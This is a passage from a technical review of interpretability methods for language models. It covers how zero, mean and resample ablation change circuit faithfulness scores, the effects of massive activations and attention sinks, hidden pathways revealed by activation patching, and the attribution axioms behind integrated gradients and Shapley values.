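Miller and colleagues then retested three published circuits. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had described the IOI circuit as a set of edges between heads but had tested it by replacing whole heads, which leaves every connection between the 26 heads in place, including those the explanation does not mention. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. When they also matched the token positions, which brought the test closest to what the explanation claimed, the median was well over 100%, far from the original 87%. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads, and ablating at every token position lowered the scores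 further.

The second circuit completes the documentation of Python functions in a small attention-only model. The original study resampled whole heads. When edges were replaced instead, averaging gave much higher scores than resampling, so a different choice of replacement could have raised or lowered confidence in the same circuit.

The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in the language model Pythia-2.8B. Replacing every component's output with its average left about 33% of the answers correct, the same as guessing. Resampling every component left 0% correct, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This is an example of spoofing in a published test, since the replacements supplied a wrong sport as well as removing the right one. The result does not refute the original study, which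 tried to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the whole circuit.

Scores also varied greatly between prompts. For the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Such extremes arise when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the score divides by the difference between them. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The separate scores are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%, but dividing the average differences gives 98%. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had averaged the differences before dividing. The extreme scores are therefore partly an artefact, but the wide middle range is not, and it means the circuit fits many individual sentences poorly.

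### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once researchers specify how to ablate the rest of the model. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they know exactly how it works. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only information about the tokens' positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which preserves it.

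Earlier researchers used zero ablation to define the correct circuit but resampling to search for it, and their three search algorithms seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and had all three algorithms search over edges, each recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

One reply is that the ablation only seems to define the task because researchers have left their question vague. They need zero ablation to learn what it takes to produce the behaviour from scratch, but should use averages over sentences where a name is due if they want to know how the model chooses between names once it is going to output one. Miller and colleagues largely agree and give the same advice for IOI.

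The reply works well for the choice between zeros and averages, which remove different information, but less well for the choice between averaging and resampling over the same sentences. Both are meant to show what happens when a component lacks information about which names are in the prompt. They give different scores because an average may be a value that never occurs, while a resampled activation carries information about particular wrong names. Stating the question more clearly does not remove either flaw. Optimal ablation is meant to fix both, but it requires fitting the replacement to the task.

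### Which dataset the mean comes from

The term "mean ablation" is also incomplete unless the dataset is named, because the mean depends on it. Suppose a head outputs 3 whenever a name is due and 0 otherwise. Its mean over IOI sentences is 3, so mean ablation preserves the signal. Over web text in which a name is due at 1% of positions, its mean is 0.03, so mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation. The advice to use mean ablation when studying how a model chooses between names therefore holds only if the mean is taken over suitable sentences, such as IOI sentences.

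The number of examples averaged also matters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used about seven sentences per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the IOI score kept rising as they added more. This is probably because an average over a few sentences still carries information about the names in them, which can mislead the rest of the model (spoofing). Averaging over more sentences dilutes that information.

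Averaging separately at each token position can also fail when prompts differ in length. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the "average" at its last position is just its own activation, so the ablation removes nothing there. Li and Janson avoided this by using one pooled average for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Averaging by position is easier when all prompts have the same length. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) averages activations at each position over a large set of arithmetic problems, none of which appear in the test.

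Some researchers still prefer mean ablation for practical reasons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that this method can put a model into unfamiliar states and remove variation that the model depends on. In early experiments, however, a stricter test based on resampling was much harder for circuits to pass, and the paper reports that mean ablation gave much more complete circuits than activation patching.

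### Later comparisons

More recent experiments confirm that the replacement can change a faithfulness score a great deal. Zhang and colleagues measured these scores for IOI and the Python documentation task:

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 26 heads found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, 402 edges found automatically | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Python, 8 heads found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
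| Python, 500 edges found automatically | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

Averaging gives a higher score than resampling for the first three circuits but a lower one for the last, so researchers can't correct for the choice by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The replacement can also determine whether an effect appears. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits did slightly better on the kind of input they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation. Zero ablation eliminated the advantage and, in two models, reversed it.

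Replacing removed components with zeros works especially badly when researchers remove much of a model. García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small for the task of completing three-letter acronyms. With zeros, they could make the model only about 20% smaller before its accuracy collapsed. With averages, they could make it 33% smaller, keeping all of its MLPs but only two attention heads, and it still got every answer right. Zero ablation can also make a set of heads look more important than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a set in a Llama model that preserved accuracy well when all other heads were zeroed, although removing the set itself did much less damage than removing the circuit. The study's explanation is that other heads can do the same job, or that zeroing the rest removes heads that interfere.

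In some experiments, the choice of replacement hardly matters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from a few examples to add one to every sum, so that 2 + 2 = 5. It reports that ablating the heads responsible made the models return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value chosen for each prompt.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found similar agreement on a larger scale. They removed circuits from five models, using six tasks, and compared the loss of accuracy under zero and mean ablation. The two losses had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLPs, and 0.80 or 0.86 for circuits of neurons, depending on how the researchers found the circuits. Even when the correlation is high, the size of an effect can depend on the replacement. In one Llama model, removing a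 set of neuron circuits did more damage than removing random neurons, but the difference fell from 0.49 of the original accuracy under zero ablation to 0.36 under mean ablation.

These studies removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, which is probably why they agree where Miller and colleagues found disagreement. A faithfulness test does the reverse and may replace 98% of the edges, so flaws in the replacement values can add up far more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests how much this matters. In its larger models, accuracy under zero ablation was 35–90% when every selected component kept all its outgoing edges, but at most 0.5% when only the selected edges remained.

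## When does an ablation put the model in a state it never reaches on its own?

A replacement value can push a model into an off-distribution state, an internal state that it does not reach on ordinary inputs. Its behavior in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Zeroing four numbers in LLaMA2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, makes it useless.

### Massive activations

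Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries in a model's residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median size was 0.2. They call an entry a massive activation if its size is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four on a given text, two at the first token and two at the first full stop or line break. These activations always occupy the same two coordinates, appear in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

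Sun and colleagues changed these entries in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. They did the same in LLaMA2-13B, which has only two such entries. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Replacement | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
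| Zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm. Zero is an ordinary value for those entries, one of which averaged 0.2 over 100 texts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so zero is 18 standard deviations from its mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the distance is about 88 standard deviations.

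Massive activations therefore resemble the component that always outputs 10. The model needs them as a fixed bias, but they carry almost no information about the input, so losing that information cannot explain the collapse under zero ablation.

### Attention sinks

After normalisation, a token with massive activations has two large coordinates and almost nothing else, so its key and value vectors are nearly the same in every text. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary keys mostly get negative scores, while the keys of these tokens get slightly positive ones. After the softmax, these tokens, called attention sinks, receive most of the attention. Since their value vectors hardly vary, they add nearly the same vector to the head's output at every position.

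Zeroing a few very large coordinates can change the scale of all the others. Suppose two of the 4,096 coordinates at the first token are 2,557 and −1,507, and the others have a typical size of 0.5. RMSNorm divides the stream by about 46, which shrinks an entry of 0.5 to about 0.01. If an ablation zeroes the two large entries, RMSNorm divides by 0.5 and the same entry becomes 1, over 90 times larger. The token loses its fixed signal, its other content enters the attention heads at full strength, and the attention it used to absorb may shift to other tokens.

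Sun and colleagues tested whether models develop massive activations because they need a bias in attention. They trained a GPT-2 model whose attention heads each had an extra learned key and value that did not come from any token. This model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and had no massive activations.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations in several model families to one layer each. In Qwen3-4B, their main example, the normalisation and the MLP in that layer together make the first token's vector hundreds of times larger. The residual stream carries the enlarged vector to later layers, and attention sinks appear in the next layer. Qwen3-4B has no special token at the start of a text, so the model must be turning many different first tokens into nearly the same vector.

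Some change to this fixed signal is tolerable. Shi and colleagues weakened it by masking, before attention, some of the coordinates that normalisation amplifies most. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 53.8% to 54.3%. The gain is small, but zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B had severely damaged the model.

### Models that tolerate zero

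Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models and found that zero is not always so destructive. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Ordinary | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
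| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

GPT-2 lost almost nothing when its massive activations were zeroed, and setting them to their means was practically harmless in every model. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would break. Size and family are not enough, since Gemma-3-4B degraded badly while the 1-billion and 12-billion versions barely changed. Zeroing tends to do more damage in models whose massive activations appear abruptly, stay constant and then vanish abruptly, but Gemma-7B does not fit this pattern. They also report that adding an extra key and value does not remove massive activations from every model.

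The distance between a replacement and the original value is therefore a poor guide to the damage an ablation does. Massive activations are large by definition, so zeroing them is a big change in OPT-6.7B too, yet its predictions stay just as good. The damage depends on how later components respond, which has to be tested by experiment.

### When the mean is not a normal state

A single head can also look important under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. A small test on Gemma-2-2B in May 2026 used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in layer 12 became active when a word or phrase was repeated. Zeroing head 3 in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, which made the head look like its main source. Replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation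 by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14% under mean ablation.

The test covered one layer of one model, used artificial sequences and left out resampling, and its percentages come from a single run. The two numbers have two possible explanations. Zero ablation may have put the model in an abnormal state that the feature happened to react to, or the head may add a constant that the feature depends on and that only zero ablation removes.

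Setting a component to its mean can put the model in a state it never reaches on its own, just as setting it to zero can. For massive activations, the mean is normal and zero is not, because their values hardly vary and so stay close to the mean. But the component that is always +1 or −1 never takes its mean value of 0. More coordinates make the problem worse. If the 64 numbers in a head's output varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the output would typically lie about 8 units from its mean, and hardly any real output would come near that mean.

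### Mixing two ordinary states

Resampling uses only values from real runs, but values that are ordinary separately may never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose that a model's ordinary states have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Two of the states on its edge are

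c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r)

Taking the first coordinate from one state and the second from the other gives c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% further than any ordinary state.

Grant and colleagues show that mixing coordinates from different ordinary states always stays inside the region of ordinary states only if that region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. Mixing can build any such combination, because each of its values appears in some ordinary state. We start with a state that has the right first coordinate, then copy in each remaining coordinate from a state that has the right value. If mixing never leaves the region, the finished combination must be inside it. Among convex regions, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition, so a disc does not.

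If the coordinates of the residual stream are correlated, the states the model reaches on its own do not fill a box, so some mixtures must fall outside the region of those states. The theorem does not show how many do, or that a particular experiment will produce one. But Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods of changing or reconstructing activations in Llama models. For each method, the difference between the resulting states and ordinary ones was larger than the difference between two sets of ordinary states.

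### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Leaving the ordinary region does not make an experiment worthless. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the computation in question. The simplest case is a change v that the next weight matrix W turns into zero:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but now affects the output, or if it sets up a change in behaviour that shows only in some contexts. Their example is a small ReLU network that takes in four numbers, h₁ to h₄:

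p = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
q = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
t = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
s = p + q + t

The network assigns a state to class A if s is positive and to class B otherwise. Each class has two ordinary states. Mean-difference patching subtracts the average of the B states from the average of the A states, which here gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). It then adds this difference to a B state to test whether the network assigns the result to A.

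| State | h | p | q | t | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

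The patch succeeds in both cases, but in case 1 it works only through t, which is dead on all four ordinary states, like the neurons that pruning revived in VGG-16. The last row shows another abnormal mean, since the network does not classify the average of the two A states as A.

A patch can also succeed on a few prompts but fail in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. After the patch, the network still classified case 1 as A when this signal was weak, but it switched to C when the signal rose above 0.75, a level at which the unpatched network would not choose C. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context.

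Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. The patched case 1 is good evidence that adding this vector can make the network choose A, but bad evidence about how the network recognises A without the patch.

### Dormant pathways

Hidden pathways had already caused a dispute over experiments that replace only one direction in a component's activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x:

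h = (x, 0, x)
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first coordinate is called disconnected because it varies with x but has no effect on y. The second is called dormant because it would affect y but is always zero. Replacing either with its value from another input does not change y.

Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1 sets h₁ + h₂ to 5, its value in the source run, and leaves h₁ − h₂ at 1. So h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2, which makes y equal to 4 + 1, or 5. This is the output the network would give for the input 5, although h₃, which normally carries the input, never changed. The difference in the disconnected coordinate h₁ between the two runs has activated the dormant coordinate h₂.

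Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. The direction was supposed to encode the order of the two names, and patching in the opposite order was supposed to give the wrong name the higher logit. They ran the search in the MLP of layer 8, to which Wang, Variengien and colleagues had given no significant role, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows what percentage of the logit difference between the correct and wrong names was removed by patching. At 100% the two logits are equal on average, and above 100% the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

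| What they replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Such parts are easy to find because the layer turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which had learned nothing about names. In the residual stream, the three results are similar, as one would expect of a direction that the model really uses. (No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so they counted only what the name movers' queries ignore.)

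In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, objected to calling this an illusion. They argued that the test would reject even h₃, the direction that plainly carries the input in the small network. Removing the disconnected part of h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculated that patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

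Replacing a direction completely requires rescaling the vector to length 1, which that calculation does not do. With rescaling, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) then passes too, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The small network is too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that a change of coordinates would swap the roles of the two directions in it.

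Wu and colleagues had stronger objections to the experiments. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they took as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting half of the logit difference is a lot for one component, since three such components would change the answer. In a separate factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly pointed out that this training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer.

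The two groups also disagree about what the effect means. Wu and colleagues think it reflects how the model spreads information over many neurons, since ordinary variation in the activations can include the disconnected directions. That is true, but it does not show that the intact model uses this MLP to pass on the order of the names. The −8% is the best evidence on that question, because replacing the whole activation inserts a state from a real run and does not require dividing the activation into parts. As Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, the MLP might still contain two signals that cancel each other, but its net contribution to the right answer would then be zero.

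### Planted pathways

In a real model, nobody knows for certain which interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose between "is" and "are", and the other between "he" and "she". Each planted unit computes

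ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the normalised input to a later MLP, u is a fixed direction and b is slightly higher than u · x ever gets on the benchmark's prompts. The unit is therefore exactly zero on all of them, and the model answers as before, but an intervention that pushes x far enough along u turns the unit on.

Liu and Chen then ran 1.4 million interventions on the residual stream and repeated each with the planted pathways switched off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Some pathways used new units, some drove one existing neuron and some drove 64. A fourth kind, called "in-range", drove 128 neurons but kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was abnormal.

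An obvious way to catch patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the patched state is from ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, includes a check of this kind. It labels a patch "pernicious" if the patched state is far from ordinary states and the patch has a large effect.

Liu and Chen found such distances unreliable. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest ordinary state had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46 at telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. This is worse than guessing, because the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to ordinary states. A plausible reason is that a planted pathway lets a small intervention change the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. On the verb task, the AUC never exceeded 0.62. The distance measure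 in reward-lens, which allows for how much ordinary states vary in each direction, had AUCs from 0.28 to 0.82 over the whole benchmark.

Their own test measures how the patch affects later layers. For every later MLP neuron at the final token, they record the range of its activations in ordinary runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the patch while clamping each neuron to its range, layer by layer. The score is how much this clamping reduces the logit difference, divided by the typical logit difference in ordinary runs. It is zero for a harmless change that has no effect on later layers, and it rises when the model's decision depends on abnormal activations.

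These are the AUCs on the pronoun task:

| Model | Nearest ordinary state | Range test, first three kinds | Range test, in-range kind | Projection first, in-range kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

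The range test does well on the first three kinds, but they suit it because each pushes single neurons out of their normal range. With new units, forcing the neurons into range practically switches the pathway off, which is how the benchmark defines a wrong-mechanism success. The in-range pathways test the method more fairly, and it misses most of them. Liu and Chen therefore tried first projecting the later activations onto directions in which similar ordinary activations vary, then forcing them into range. This helped a good deal in the Pythia models, but performance stayed near chance in GPT-2 and Qwen.

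The benchmark also supports the worry about searching for directions. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task in models with the first three kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes depended on these planted shortcuts rather than the model's own mechanism. In GPT-2, penalizing abnormal later activations cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and the search still succeeded 87–89% of the time. On the verb task, where the model's own signal is strong, DAS in GPT-2 mostly did not use the pathways, even without the penalty.

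### How often it happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect but not how common such pathways are, so Liu and Chen applied the range test to unmodified models and counted the successes that lost more than a typical logit difference. With ordinary patching methods, including DAS, these were at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and Pythia, and there were none in Qwen2.5-7B.

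Liu and Chen also tried to provoke the problem by barring DAS from the direction it would normally find and from the main directions in which ordinary states vary. In Pythia-6.9B, with just one main direction barred, none of the 2,232 successes failed the test. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the 154 successes on the verb task failed. They treat these failures only as candidates because, without a planted pathway to switch off, they cannot confirm that the mechanism was wrong, and because forcing neurons into range may trigger self-repair that distorts the score.

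The low rates are good evidence against the first three kinds of hidden pathway, but not against the in-range kind, which depends on abnormal combinations of normal activations. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes of the first three kinds but at most 2.6% of the in-range kind. Unmodified models could therefore contain many in-range pathways, and the test would miss nearly all of them. The test also ignores attention heads and every position except the last.

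The rates also do not apply to faithfulness tests, because each intervention changed the residual stream at only one position in one layer, with everything else taken from an ordinary run. A faithfulness test replaces most of the model at once.

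## Which attribution axioms do these methods break?

A faithfulness test replaces many components at once and gives one number for the whole circuit. An attribution method gives each component a score for its share of the output. The simplest method is to ablate one component at a time, but redundancy can keep the resulting scores from adding up to the output, as it did with the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small.

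Researchers have proposed axioms, or rules, that attribution scores should follow. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned to axioms because they could not determine by experiment which method was best. If altering some pixels lowered a model's output, the pixels might have mattered, or the altered image might have been unlike any the model was trained on.

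### Six axioms

Let F(x) be the output on an input x, and let x′ be the baseline. The variables that receive scores are usually pixels or words, but they can also be the activations in one layer, with F standing for the rest of the network. The axioms are:

- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ in only one variable and F(x) differs from F(x′), that variable's score is not zero.
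- Dummy: if F does not depend on a variable, its score is zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping two variables never changes F, and the two have the same value in x and the same value in x′, their scores are equal.
- Linearity: the scores for cF + dG are c times the scores for F plus d times the scores for G.
- Implementation invariance: if two networks give the same output on every input, their scores are the same.

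The dummy axiom is closely related to the null player axiom from game theory. Let v(S) be the output when the variables in a set S take their values from x and all others take theirs from x′. Variable i is a null player if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, and the axiom requires its score to be zero. Every dummy is a null player, but a variable can be a null player for a particular x and x′ even though F depends on it.

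### Two functions that separate the methods

Single ablation gives variable i the score

F(x) − F(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

Gradient times activation estimates this difference from the slope of F at x:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, average the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

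The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on cooperative games. All variables start at the baseline and switch to their actual values one at a time, in random order. A variable's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its turn comes:

Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and n is the number of variables.

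Two small functions, min(1, a + b) and ab, show how these methods differ. Let a = b = 1, with a baseline of 0 for both variables. Either variable alone gives the full output of min(1, a + b), but ab is 0 if either variable is at its baseline. Both functions rise from 0 at the baseline to 1, so the scores for each must add up to 1 to satisfy completeness.

| Method | Scores for min(1, a + b) | Scores for ab |
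|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

For min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1, removing a leaves min(1, 0 + 1), which is still 1, and the slope is zero because a + b is already above the cap. Along the straight line from the zero baseline, the slope with respect to each variable is 1 until a and b reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so integrated gradients give each variable 0.5. In the Shapley calculation for this function, the first variable added contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. For the product ab, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 1.

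Single ablation fails completeness in both cases, with totals of 0 and 2, but satisfies the other five axioms. It satisfies sensitivity even though it assigns zero to both variables in min(1, a + b), because that axiom covers only cases where a single variable differs from the baseline. Gradient times activation fails completeness and sensitivity. For min(1, a + b) with a = 2 and b = 0, only a differs from the baseline and the output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at a = 2 is zero, so the attribution to a is also zero.

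Integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all six axioms, but they give the same scores for both functions. A researcher who sees 0.5 and 0.5 cannot tell whether removing *a* would destroy the output or leave it unchanged. Single ablation distinguishes the two cases, because its scores are 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

Attribution scores that satisfy completeness therefore do not predict a circuit's faithfulness score. If the variables are a model's components, their Shapley values add up to v(all) − v(none), which is also the denominator of the faithfulness score. A circuit containing only a has half of this total for both min(1, a + b) and the product ab, but its faithfulness score is 1 for the first function and 0 for the second.

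All these scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is 1 instead of 0, it is identical to the input, so every method gives every variable a score of zero. These scores satisfy completeness because the difference in output is also zero. Mean ablation can have nearly the same effect. If a and b are each 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, their means are 0.5, and min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) is still 1, so replacing both variables with their means doesn't change the output.

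### Null players in ReLU and SiLU networks

A neuron is a null player within its layer when its activation equals its baseline. Khakzar and colleagues prove this for a dead ReLU neuron with a zero baseline. Such a neuron is not a dummy, because later layers would respond if it were active.

Suppose the rest of the network only adds a neuron's activation to some other terms. All four methods then give the neuron the same score, its activation minus its baseline:

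| Neuron | Activation | Mean | Score, zero baseline | Score, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ReLU neuron | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| ReLU neuron at its mean | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Quiet SiLU neuron | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| SiLU neuron at its mean | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

Whether the baseline is zero or the mean, the null players are the neurons whose activations equal it. When activations are dense, hardly any neuron is exactly at zero or its mean. The null player axiom then excludes almost no neurons, and a method that satisfies completeness spreads the output over nearly every neuron in the layer.

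Even in a ReLU network, a dead neuron is no longer guaranteed a score of zero when the method ablates neurons in several layers together. In the four-neuron network from the discussion of pruning, d was dead but turned on when b was removed. Treating all four neurons as players, and computing v(S) by rerunning the network with only S kept, gives these Shapley values:

| Neuron | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
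| Shapley value | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The scores add up to 1, the output of the full network. The dead neuron d gets a positive score for what it does in pruned networks, and b gets a negative one for suppressing d. These scores are correct as averages over ablations but misleading as a description of the ordinary run, in which d contributed nothing.

### Integrated gradients for hidden neurons

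Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden neurons. As the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x, their measure, conductance, adds up the changes in the output that pass through a neuron h:

∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα

Conductances in one layer satisfy completeness. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) that these conductances equal integrated gradients computed on the layer itself, along the path its activations follow. This path is usually curved, whereas Khakzar and colleagues scaled the activations up from zero along a straight line.

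The difference matters for dead neurons. Suppose h rises linearly from 0 to 1 and then falls linearly back to 0 as the input x goes from 0 to 1. The output is h · x. Although h is zero at both ends, its conductance is −0.5, because h rises while x is small and falls while x is large. A second neuron that copies x has a conductance of 0.5, so the total is 0, as completeness requires. Integrated gradients along a straight line between the layer's two states would give both neurons zero.

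Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with other scores on an image classifier with 5,484 convolutional filters. For each score and each of 100 images, they ablated the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and correlated the filters' scores with the resulting drops in the class score. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They warned that this test favours gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient.

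In a second test, they trained small classifiers on the filters that each method ranked highest for a set of image classes. With five filters, average accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. With twenty, it was 88% and 84%. So the method that best matched single ablations was not the best at finding filters that identify a class.

### Why implementation invariance stops at the input

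Implementation invariance makes sense for inputs because two networks that compute the same function respond to every pixel in the same way, so a difference in their pixel scores would reflect only how they are built. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) accordingly interprets the axiom as requiring scores not to depend on the implementation, including the architecture.

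A circuit, however, is a claim about the implementation. In the four-neuron network, the pathway consisting of a and c computes the same function as the one consisting of a and d, and a researcher wants to know which of them the full network uses. Two equivalent networks may also have different numbers of neurons, with no way to match the neurons up, in which case the axiom does not specify which scores should be equal.

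A weaker version of implementation invariance does carry over. If the variables are the activations in one layer, their scores should not depend on how the later layers compute the output from them. Integrated gradients on that layer meet this condition because the gradient depends only on the function that the later layers compute.

### Several Shapley values

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing v satisfies his axioms. But a neural network does not come with a v, so researchers have to decide what it means for a variable to be absent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several choices. One sets absent variables to a fixed baseline, as in zero or mean ablation. Another takes them from random examples and averages the outputs, as in resampling. A third, based on conditional expectations, averages the output only over examples that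 match x on the variables that are present.

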